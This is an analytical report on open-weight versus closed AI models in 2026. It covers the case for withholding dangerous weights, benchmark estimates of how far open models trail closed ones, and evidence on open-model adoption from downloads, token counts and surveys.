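Closed developers can withdraw a model, and Anthropic has done so. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. As Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, recounts, Anthropic suspended access for all customers and restored it once the government lifted the restrictions. Moonshot could not do the same with copies of Kimi K3 on other people's machines. For anyone worried about catastrophic misuse, this is a reason for caution. (For anyone running a business on Fable 5, it was a reason to want weights that nobody can switch off.)

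Amodei doesn't set the argument out step by step, and it takes his June proposal as well as his July statement to reach a conclusion about withholding weights. In full, it needs something like these premises:

1. Nobody can recall published weights, and their developer can't reliably keep safeguards on them or see how people use them.
2. Above some level of capability, a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, or cause one itself.
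3. Giving everyone such a model would help attackers more than defenders.
4. Keeping the weights private would keep the capability away from attackers for a useful length of time.
5. Tests before release can identify the models that are above this level.
6. The harm that this prevents is worth more than the benefits that people would lose.

The conclusion is that developers should not publish the weights of models above that level.

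The first five premises are empirical, and the sixth is a value judgement that depends on facts about harms and benefits. Only the premise that released weights cannot be recalled is close to certain. Safeguards might improve, and Amodei himself mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules, which may make open weights safer.

On the third premise, Amodei disagrees with the signatories of the open letter, who expect broad access to help defenders. He thinks it is at least as likely to favour attackers, and that biology is the worst case. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while making and distributing a defence would take years. He wants testing to settle the question, but it can settle only part of it, because testing a model can show whether it gives useful instructions for making a pathogen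 but not how fast a country could vaccinate its population.

The fourth premise looks the most doubtful. If open models are four months behind, a single developer that withholds its weights delays public access to similar capabilities by a few months, unless other developers withhold theirs too. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China, which he thinks is possible because biological weapons threaten China as well. Withheld weights may also be stolen, and Anthropic warns investors that its own are a high-value target for state-sponsored thieves.

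A few months could still be useful. A developer that waits can release the weights later, but it can't take them back once they are out, so waiting is the safer mistake if people use the time to learn something or build defences. Anthropic tried to use the time this way by giving security companies early access. But developers have been too cautious before. Bau recalls that in 2019 OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and that it "turned out to be fine".

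In April, Lambert (2026) objected on the podcast *Interconnects* that people were reacting to Mythos by turning many unknowns into one broad policy against open models, which could leave defenders less prepared. This is a fair criticism of a general ban, but a weaker one of a rule that applies only to models that fail a specific test.

### Commercial interest and concentrated power

Closed developers would gain if the strongest open models disappeared. In its filing, Anthropic lists copying and distillation among its business risks because they could make its models less distinctive and let competitors charge less.

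A testing rule that treats open and closed models alike could also affect them differently. If a closed model fails a test, its developer can add filters, limit who has access and try again. The developer of an open model has fewer options, since users can remove filters. Mandatory testing could therefore amount to an unintended ban on the strongest open weights.

In August, Amodei responded on X to the charge that Anthropic is acting out of self-interest. He said Anthropic designs its proposals to slow down the leading companies rather than those catching up, and pointed to SB 53, a California law it supported that exempts companies below $500 million. Anthropic also gave up sales by holding back Mythos Preview. This doesn't prove that its motives are pure, but its motives don't change how dangerous it would be to release the strongest weights. Its commercial interest is a good reason to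 have someone else run the tests, as Amodei's June proposal would require.

A better reply to the irreversibility argument is that secrecy concentrates power. If only a few companies hold the strongest models, outsiders have to trust them, as the signatories of the open letter complained. A few people can also control the company itself. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a company owned by its seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, although a trust with no financial stake will choose most of the board. In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, Lambert suggests that if open models overtook closed ones, the industry's profits would collapse but the balance of power would be more stable in the long run.

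Amodei agrees that AI tends to concentrate power, but thinks open weights help only a little, because they shift power to whoever has the most chips. Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3 partly supports his view. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that demand overwhelmed Moonshot's computers within three days, so the company had to stop taking new subscribers. But because the weights are public, customers don't depend on Moonshot and can leave any host they distrust. Amodei would rather constrain the leading companies through public institutions. That could work, but it requires institutions strong enough to overrule those companies, and the testing regime he proposed in June would have to be built first.

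## How far open models trail the best closed ones

The further open models trail the best closed ones, the more time a developer gains by keeping its weights private. Estimates of the gap from 2026 range from five weeks to eight months or more. Some of that spread reflects real changes in the gap, since both open and closed developers kept releasing models. But much of it comes from which tests researchers chose and how they converted scores into months.

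### Three ways to measure the gap

The simplest measure is a weighted average. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs each model through a set of tests (nine in July 2026) and combines the results into its Intelligence Index, which goes from 0 to 100. Mozilla took its three-point gap from this index. The score depends on the choice of tests and weights. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculates that 58% of the weight goes to agent work and short coding problems, and so treats the index as a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general ability.

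The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, leaves most of the weighting to a statistical model. It uses item response theory, a method for comparing students by working out their ability and the difficulty of each exam question together. Each AI model has a single unknown capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, which is the capability needed to score 50%, and a slope, a, which describes how steeply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

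σ(a(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A computer then finds the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores at once. A model doesn't need a score on every test, and an easy test has little influence on the ranking of two strong models.

To convert the gap in ECI scores into months, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. On average, open models lagged by four months and scored eight points lower, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points.

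Epoch AI's test for "not significantly better" is lenient toward open models. Epoch AI reran its analysis many times on randomly redrawn benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the runs. If it had required a higher score outright, the average lag would have been six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it was released in April, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier.

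The third measure is the length of tasks that models can complete. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Mozilla fitted trend lines to METR's data and found that open models lag by about 4.4 months.

### What a 4.4-month lag means

Mozilla estimates that the time horizon of the best closed models, meaning the length of the tasks they can handle, doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means the best closed model can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as the best open one can. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours, so an open model 4.4 months behind it would have a horizon of about 7 hours.

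Mozilla's summary makes the limits sound much sharper than they are when it says that open and closed models can both do tasks of under eight hours and that neither can do tasks of more than twelve. Opus 4.6 fails about half of twelve-hour tasks and completes some longer ones. A buyer who needs nine successes out of ten would have to give either kind of model much shorter tasks.

Mozilla also found that open models' horizons double every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. Open models therefore gain 1/3.9 − 1/5.5 = 0.075 of a doubling per month. They are 0.8 of a doubling behind, so at these rates they would catch up in 0.8/0.075, or about 11 months, around August 2027.

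This forecast is weak because it depends on a small difference between two uncertain growth rates. If open models' time horizons doubled every 5 months instead of every 3.9, they would take almost four years to catch up. scaling01 puts the recent doubling time for AI models at about four months. If closed models doubled at that rate and the lag were still 4.4 months, open models would need 14 years to catch up. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction of METR's work.

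There is also reason to expect open developers to slow down as they approach the frontier. Developers that are behind can copy proven methods and distill stronger models. Both advantages shrink as the gap closes, and nobody has yet seen how fast open developers improve without them.

One forecast that open models would catch up has already failed. In *Prediction*, Dborin (June 2026) fitted a line to the shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis index, and it reached zero on December 3, 2026. Dborin didn't believe the result and repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks, where the average lag was almost flat at just under five months. On December 3, the best open model was 93 days behind on a different Artificial Analysis index. scaling01's trend lines also differ by index, with Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index but never on the ECI.

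### Kimi K3's uneven results

Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to API customers on July 16, 2026, and published the weights on July 27. The model uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, according to its model card (Hugging Face, *Kimi K3*). Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it at 57 on the Intelligence Index, 13 points above Kimi K2.6 and behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

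Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks of its own choosing. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Twenty-four of the 35 tested vision or agent work, and none tested long documents or serious mathematics. When Epoch AI ran K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

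The results below come partly from Moonshot and partly from outsiders. LMArena is a site where people compare the work of two models without knowing which is which. Elo is a rating system borrowed from chess.

| Kind of work | Test | Kimi K3 | Closed models | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building web pages | Frontend Code Arena | 1679 Elo, first | All lower | LMArena, from developers' votes |
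| Working in a terminal | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 88.8 | Moonshot |
| Fixing reported software problems | FrontierSWE | 81.2 | Fable 5: 86.6 | Moonshot |
| Expert knowledge work | GDPval-AA v2 | 1668 Elo | Fable 5: 1760 Elo | Artificial Analysis |
| Long office projects | AA-Briefcase (private) | 1547 Elo, second | Fable 5 higher | Artificial Analysis |

K3's strongest result, in web coding, comes from an independent evaluator, LMArena, where it led in six of the seven categories of web page. Moonshot itself measured the near-tie in terminal work and K3's wins on three other tests of agents: Program Bench, SpreadsheetBench 2 and BrowseComp.

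K3 is 92 Elo points behind Fable 5 in expert knowledge work. Elo converts a difference in ratings into an expected share of wins, so K3 would lose about 63% of head-to-head comparisons with Fable 5 (1/(1 + 10^(−92/400)) = 63%). By the same formula, it would beat Opus 4.8, which was seven weeks old, in about 60% of comparisons, and Kimi K2.6 in 94%.

Mozilla also lists handling very long inputs among the strengths of closed models. It reports that when a test hid several facts in a million tokens of text, Gemini 3.1 Pro retrieved 89% of them and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%. These figures don't cover K3, which accepts inputs of the same length, and Moonshot's 35 benchmarks don't show how well K3 uses them. Moonshot concedes that K3's conversation is less polished than that of its closed rivals.

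On the Intelligence Index, scaling01 found that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. K3's preliminary ECI score of 155.5 fell between those of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, about three times its lag on the Intelligence Index in the same week. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimates the lag at 95 days, from OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 on April 23 to July 27, when K3's weights became public. Raschka counts from the release of the weights rather than the opening of the API, and uses the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis keeps on a common scale so that old and new models can be compared.

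### Saturated tests and private ones

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer show which is better. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from its index on September 4 for this reason. It also doubled the weight of private tests to 40%, since developers can't prepare for questions they haven't seen.

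The best evidence on private tests comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US Department of Commerce. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring. DeepSeek's own results put the model about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then two months old, but in CAISI's tests it performed like GPT-5, then eight months old. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, and it reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA Diamond to check that it had set the model up properly.

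CAISI also uses a version of item response theory, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, a 460-point difference that gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much the measured gap depends on the choice of test. GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open model when it came out in June.

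| Test (score in %) | Access | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025, school mathematics | Public | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100 |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | Public | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software | Public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language | Private | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

The gap looks wide on PortBench, although it looks closed in the first two rows of the table. PortBench is private, and open developers may train harder for public tests, an explanation Epoch AI considers plausible. But PortBench is also much more difficult than the mathematics test, so the table can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of difficulty. Open models don't always do badly on private tests either, since K3 came second only to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, which is also private.

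CAISI's evaluations don't yet show a trend. In December 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, then the best Chinese model, scored below GPT-5 and the older Opus 4 on software engineering, although it beat both on one set of mathematics problems. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, reported that CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro showed the gap widening over time. Two months later, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be level with GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. SemiAnalysis, using different tests, also found that GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2.

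Epoch AI's stricter rule also gives a gap of six months, so six months is a better estimate of the general gap for the first half of 2026 than four. Tests of particular skills mostly give similar results. In hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap at six to seven months, although CAISI put GLM-5.2 only about four months behind. Open models were about seven months behind on Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, described in *Open-weight models*.

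### Closed models that nobody can buy

All these comparisons use the date a closed model was released, but the company that built it has it earlier. Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026. Anthropic announced the model on April 7 and did not release Fable 5, a model of similar ability, until June 9.

Leaving out a model like Mythos Preview understates the gap in points. scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would score 161 on the ECI, with a 90% interval of 158 to 166. In late April, the best open model, Kimi K2.6, was 7.8 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, which customers could buy, and about 9.4 points behind Mythos Preview's estimated score.

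The lag in months, by contrast, depends on when closed models first reached the open model's level, so a withheld model far above that level doesn't change it. scaling01 therefore found that counting Mythos Preview made no difference to K3's lag. The delay before each closed release does affect the lag. SemiAnalysis assumes that Mythos Preview finished training in mid-February, which would be 114 days before Fable 5 came out. If an open developer published its weights as soon as they were ready, a delay that long would make the lag understate the closed developer's lead by almost four months.

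Such delays can't easily explain why open models seem to be catching up faster, though, because they aren't new. SemiAnalysis points out that OpenAI held back GPT-4 for 218 days after it finished training.

scaling01's trend lines projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement, but that now looks too slow. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, and the model scored higher on the Progress Index than any closed model released before September, including Fable 5. If Fable 5 is about as good as Mythos Preview, open models took seven months to catch up with Mythos Preview. An ECI score for K3.1 Pro would test the forecast more fairly, because scaling01 used that scale.

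### The gap in December 2026

Mozilla's figures went out of date almost immediately. It collected them on September 1, when K3 was three points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index and five behind on the ECI. Fable 5.1 came out the same day. By September 4, Artificial Analysis had also tested GPT-6 Astra, which scored four points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. It ranked Moonshot fifth among AI developers. The ECI standings also changed. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists GPT-6 Astra at 166, Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162.

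K3.1 Pro then cut the lag to 64 days. Closed developers responded within weeks. By November 17, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

On December 3, Raschka put the closed model Fable 5.2 at 368 on the Progress Index and Moonshot's open model K3.1 Pro at 337. K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, because Fable 5.1 had reached its level on September 1. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, 29 days earlier. It grows by a day each day between open releases, so a lag measured on release day shows open models at their best. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind, although Amazon had published its weights only two days earlier.

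So the best open model is about three months behind by this measure. If K3.1 Pro resembles K3, it would be perhaps two or three months further behind on the ECI and on CAISI's tests.

It is harder to measure how much of this gap customers would notice. K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own set of agent benchmarks, but the firm's staff still preferred Fable 5 for daily work. They said this was because Anthropic has built better products around its model and because benchmarks are an imperfect stand-in for real work. High scores don't guarantee good work from closed models either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, not even the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

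### Is the gap shrinking?

SemiAnalysis makes the best case that open models are catching up faster. It divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. Each began when a closed developer jumped ahead, and with each new era open developers took about half as long to catch up. They needed 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, and 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which SemiAnalysis treats as the start of the agent era. But three eras are a very small sample, and the result depends on which model marks the start of an era. If the agent era began with GPT-5.2 instead, catching up took six months. The method also measures only the time open models take to pass the first closed model of an era, and closed developers have released better models by then.

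Epoch AI's figures suggest that the gap has widened slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026. Raschka's figures for the lag at release rose from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 to 130 for DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, then fell to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The latest lag is the shortest of the four, but only a week shorter than Llama's.

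To settle the question, an independent tester would need to choose a large set of private tasks in advance, covering many kinds of work and hard enough that the best models still fail most of them. It would run every leading model, open or closed, on them at release, with the same tools and computing budget. It would also host the open models itself, so that a badly configured provider couldn't lower their scores. As models mastered the old tasks, the tester would add harder ones and run some older models on those too, so that old and new scores could be compared on the same scale.

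The tester would then calculate the lag for every day, as Epoch AI does, but under the stricter rule. It would also publish a second version that dates closed models from the end of training, which would require developers to share those dates and give it access to unreleased models. Such access is possible, since CAISI has tested Mythos Preview. CAISI also has private tests and runs open models on its own servers, but it publishes evaluations of single models rather than a regular series.

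Researchers would have to track the lag through at least one more jump like the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 to tell whether the gap is shrinking, because the lag tends to be shortest just before closed developers find something new. If the average lag fell from six months to three and stayed near three after the jump, the gap would be shrinking, but if it went back to six, open developers would be as far behind as before.

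## How much open models are used: downloads, tokens and surveys

A lag of about three months need not deter people from using open models if most of their work doesn't require the best model available. It is hard to establish how many people use them, because no single organisation sees all the use. Researchers count downloads, count the tokens that pass through marketplaces, or survey developers and managers. In counts from autumn 2026, open models' share of tokens ranges from 19% to 72%, while 79% of developers in one survey use them. The token counts all show that the share rose quickly during 2026. Open models' most plausible share of the tokens that businesses buy is between a fifth and a third, far below their share on OpenRouter, the marketplace that reports quote most often.

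### What downloads measure

Nobody can download a closed model, so download counts can be used to compare open models with each other but not with closed ones.

Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face from November 2023 to March 2026. By the end, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. A year earlier, American models had led Chinese ones by 177 million to 97 million. Most of China's total belongs to one company. Alibaba's Qwen family had 942 million downloads, about twice as many as Meta's Llama. All the other Chinese models together had about 208 million, less than a third of the American total. (Lambert and Brand also mention a total of over 3 billion for the models they track, although their regional figures add up to 2.04 billion. The larger number may include suspicious spikes that they later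 removed.)

Qwen leads by even more among derivatives. Its share of new fine-tunes and other adaptations rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month, so 69% may be a temporary high, but the share had been at least 40% since May 2025. Derivative counts can also mislead, because uploading a variant takes almost no effort. Lambert and Brand attribute an odd spike in June 2024 to spam that got through their filters.

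Their definition of a download covers any request to Hugging Face for a model's files, whether from a person or a program. Many software projects test their code automatically, and each test may fetch a model again. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a popular program for running models, whose tests download a tiny model called OPT-125M that hardly anyone uses. This raises the counts for small models most, because they are the easiest to fetch and test. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand counted. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as all the models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Mistral.

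Heavy use of a large model, however, can add very little to the download count. A bank that downloads Kimi K3 once and runs it on a thousand chips adds one download. A cloud company that stores the weights and serves the model to a million customers might also add only one. The count also excludes downloads from other sites, such as ModelScope in China.

Lambert and Brand removed suspicious spikes only from their data up to July 2025, and Qwen gained about two-thirds of its downloads after that. Longpre and colleagues cleaned their data more strictly. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 of 1.88 million models, with 2.2 billion downloads. For their rankings, they also excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps fetching old models long after people have stopped using them.

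For models created in the year to August 2025, this method attributes 17.1% of downloads to Chinese developers and 15.8% to American ones. This confirms that China had moved ahead by then, but the lead looks small. More than half of the downloads were of models uploaded by individuals and online groups. The largest publisher, with 16.4% of downloads, was lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models for home computers.

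The stricter count also puts DeepSeek ahead of Qwen, by 9.6% to 4.6%. Lambert and Brand's figures put Qwen ahead, with 325 million downloads by September 2025, while DeepSeek reached 128 million only in January 2026. The studies differ partly because Longpre and colleagues include image generators and text classifiers, and credit a repackaged Qwen model to whoever uploaded it. Repeated automated downloads probably also explain some of Qwen's lead in Lambert and Brand's figures.

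### Adjusting for a model's size and age

Comparing the total downloads of a small, old model and a large, new one is unfair to the new one. Lambert and Brand therefore propose the Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM, which compares each model with others of similar size at the same age:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

D is the number of downloads model m had t days after its release. C₁₀ is the number the tenth-placed model in the same size class, b, had at that age. A score above 1 means the model is doing better than the tenth-placed model did. Lambert and Brand use tenth place rather than the average because one very popular model can raise a class's average to roughly ten times its median.

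Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, for example, had 166,000 downloads after seven days. The tenth-placed model with 1 to 5 billion parameters had 24,000 at the same age, so Qwen3.5-4B scored 166,000 / 24,000, or about 7. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 429,000 downloads after seven days and scored 19.

After 60 days, the two models had almost the same number of downloads, but the bar had risen to 1.5 million for small models and was below half a million for models with 100 to 250 billion parameters. The table shows the seven most downloaded models at 60 days among the 14 that Lambert and Brand studied in detail.

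| Model | Developer | Size class (billions of parameters) | Downloads after 60 days | RAM after 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Alibaba | 10–50 | 12.7 million | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek OCR | DeepSeek | 1–5 | 9.4 million | 6.1 |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | Over 250 | 6.6 million | 9.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 100–250 | 6.5 million | 13.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Alibaba | 1–5 | 6.3 million | 4.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | Over 250 | 5.6 million | 7.7 |
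| Nemotron 3 Super | Nvidia | 100–250 | 5.2 million | 11.0 |

gpt-oss-120b is fourth by downloads and first by RAM, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super moves from seventh to second. Lambert and Brand take this as a sign that American models are more popular than their raw totals suggest.

Part of that result comes from weak competition. As of May 2026, gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million total downloads, while the next most popular model in its size class had 6.1 million.

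RAM doesn't remove automated downloads either, and early scores can mislead. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.59 after 90 days, with 648,000 downloads, and Lambert and Brand list it among the disappointments. By May 23, 2026, it had 16 million downloads, and only three other models in its class had more.

### Tokens on OpenRouter

Unlike downloads, token counts allow a direct comparison between open and closed models, as long as the same marketplace sells both.

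Nagle and Yue found that open models handled between 15% and 30% of OpenRouter's tokens from May to September 2025, and 21% on average. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole year and puts the share at about 25% in January, 45% in August and 25% again in December, after developers took up Grok Code Fast 1, a closed model from Elon Musk's xAI. The August figure is doubtful, because Nagle and Yue found no share above 30% on OpenRouter that summer, and Demirer and colleagues write elsewhere in their paper that the share stayed below 30%.

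The rise in 2026 is much clearer. On August 3, DeepSeek overtook Google in requests on OpenRouter, ending Google's 51 weeks in first place, according to Mozilla. In August as a whole, eight of the ten models with the most tokens were open. By November, open models handled 71.7% of tokens, up from 26.8% a year earlier, according to SnipVote's *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (2026), a summary of a Hugging Face announcement.

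Eight of the top ten models in OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) for early September were open, but that count doesn't measure open models' share of use. OpenRouter ranks each version of a model separately, and the top ten included two versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash. It also included free versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and MiniMax's M3, and people who choose a free model haven't shown that they would pay for it. OpenRouter warns that a token total is not a count of users, requests or spending, and that some models write more than others.

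Agents have made this problem worse. An agent may call a model dozens of times to finish one task and reread its earlier work each time. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that agents' share of tokens rose from 19% in December 2025 to 79% in November 2026. A company that uses a cheap open model for repetitive steps and a closed model for difficult ones will send most of its tokens to the open model, even if it would rather lose the open model than the closed one.

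Open models' share also depends heavily on one developer, DeepSeek. According to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash handled 77.8 trillion tokens in a week in early December 2026, down 28% from the week before. That implies about 108 trillion tokens in the earlier week, more than two-fifths of OpenRouter's total of around 250 trillion. If a closed company launched an equally cheap model, the open share could drop as suddenly as it did in 2025, apparently because of Grok Code Fast 1.

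### Who uses OpenRouter

Nagle and Yue estimated that OpenRouter carried just under 1% of the market in 2025. They thought its users were probably more willing than most to try open models, since they had chosen a service designed for switching suppliers. Switching is also easier there than for a company that has built its software around OpenAI's API. OpenRouter's data exclude companies that run open models on their own machines, but also those that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

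Demirer and colleagues describe OpenRouter's typical customer as a young company that makes apps. Nearly half of the tokens in their data were for programming and about 15% were for role-play, so the data doesn't reflect how a hospital or an insurer uses AI. Longpre and colleagues suspect that OpenRouter's data is also biased toward models that have no API elsewhere.

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, is a useful comparison because its customers are more likely to be established companies. Azure offered open models from Meta and DeepSeek alongside OpenAI's closed ones, but Demirer and colleagues found that only OpenAI's were widely used there up to June 2025. Azure also handled about 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of that year, roughly as many as OpenRouter handled in all of 2025. These figures are weak evidence about today, because they predate the surge in open models and Microsoft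 was OpenAI's main commercial partner. But they show that OpenRouter's data could badly misrepresent which models larger companies use.

OpenRouter's data also make downloads look like a poor guide to heavy use. Lambert and Brand say that all the usage data they found correlate strongly with downloads. But Llama, second only to Qwen in downloads, had dropped out of OpenRouter's ten most-used open models by August 2025. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, which had very few downloads, accounted for 27.2% of the tokens that the ten leading open models handled in January 2026. (Lambert and Brand's figures for OpenRouter cover only those ten models each month. When they report that Chinese models reached 72.7% of tokens, they mean 72.7% of that group's tokens, not of all the traffic.)

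### Token counts from other companies

Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, runs a similar service called AI Gateway. Open models handled 11% of its tokens in April 2026 and 29% in June (Vercel, *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens*, 2026). Their share rose to 36% in July (Vercel, *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%*, 2026) and 56% in August, their first majority (Kitson, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, 2026). Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) gives a higher figure, 62%, but that was the record for a single day, August 22.

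Vercel's monthly figures up to July, if anything, understate the use of open models. They count only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, and only when those companies serve their own models. They exclude Qwen, gpt-oss and Kimi models hosted by anyone other than Moonshot. As on OpenRouter, DeepSeek accounts for most of the growth, rising from under 1% of Vercel's tokens in April to a quarter in July.

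Open models' tokens also seem to come from a fairly small group of customers. Only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers had an open model in production in June, when open models handled 29% of all tokens. Customers also change their mix of models quickly. Three-quarters of the teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July changed at least a tenth of their mix between the two months.

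Databricks, which sells data and AI software to companies, has figures from more than 10,000 organisations that use its Unity Gateway, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise : Databricks révèle l’essor des modèles ouverts et du multi-fournisseur* (2026). Open models' share of tokens there rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November, according to Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026). This is the best sign so far that the surge has spread beyond start-ups. But Databricks' customers may not be typical, because companies that need a gateway for several models are more likely to use an open one.

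### What developers and managers report

In May 2026, the research firm SlashData, working with Mozilla, surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. According to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, half of them used both open and closed models, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones, so 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Everyone in the sample already worked with AI, so these are not shares of all developers.

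More respondents used open models (79%) than closed ones (71%), but fewer had open models in production. Among users of open models, 51% had reached production, compared with 63% of closed-model users. As a share of everyone surveyed, that is 40% for open models (0.79 × 0.51) and 45% for closed ones (0.71 × 0.63).

Larger companies account for most of the gap. Among closed-model users, 54% had reached production at businesses with 2 to 50 employees, compared with 73% at companies with more than 1,000. For open models, the share stayed between 53% and 57% at companies of every size, which is why SlashData attributes the gap to a lack of tools rather than money.

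That may be right, but poor tools should hurt small companies most, and small companies get open models into production about as often as closed ones. Closed suppliers may just be better at selling to large organisations. Mozilla notes that these suppliers include security and privacy certifications as standard, which a big company's legal department may care about more than its developers do.

Mozilla also compared developers who had stopped using open models with those who still used them. Infrastructure cost was the most common complaint overall, narrowly ahead of security, privacy or compliance at 26%. Developers who had stopped were more likely than current users to name operational problems, but no more likely to name cost or compliance. Few of SlashData's respondents complained about performance, though developers who rejected open models as too weak without trying them would have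 had no reason to answer.

The answers varied by region. In South Asia, 39% of respondents worried about security, privacy or compliance, compared with 18% in Greater China. Adoption was highest in Greater China and the rest of East Asia, at 89%. Closed models were ahead only in South America and Western Europe.

Surveys of organisations also find wide use. In McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI*, an earlier survey, 63% of respondents said their organisation used an open-source AI model. Of 259 executives surveyed by Capgemini, 58% expected to use more open-weight models, according to EconoTimes' *58% of Executives Asked About Model Portfolios Expect More Open-Weight AI Use* (2026). Plans are weaker evidence than use, and not every manager knows what their company uses. In a September 2026 survey of organisations with at least 100 employees, 27% of those that answered could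 not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight, according to VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026).

The most-quoted enterprise figures come from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. For its *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 400 American decision-makers in September. According to the Chinese news report *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (凤凰网, 2026), Menlo found that open models' share rose from 11% to 19% in a year. Menlo also estimates that token use grew 22.5-fold for open models and 12.1-fold for closed ones. The 19% appears to be a share of tokens, because those growth rates would raise a token share of 11% to (0.11 × 22.5) / (0.11 × 22.5 + 0.89 × 12.1), or 18.7%.

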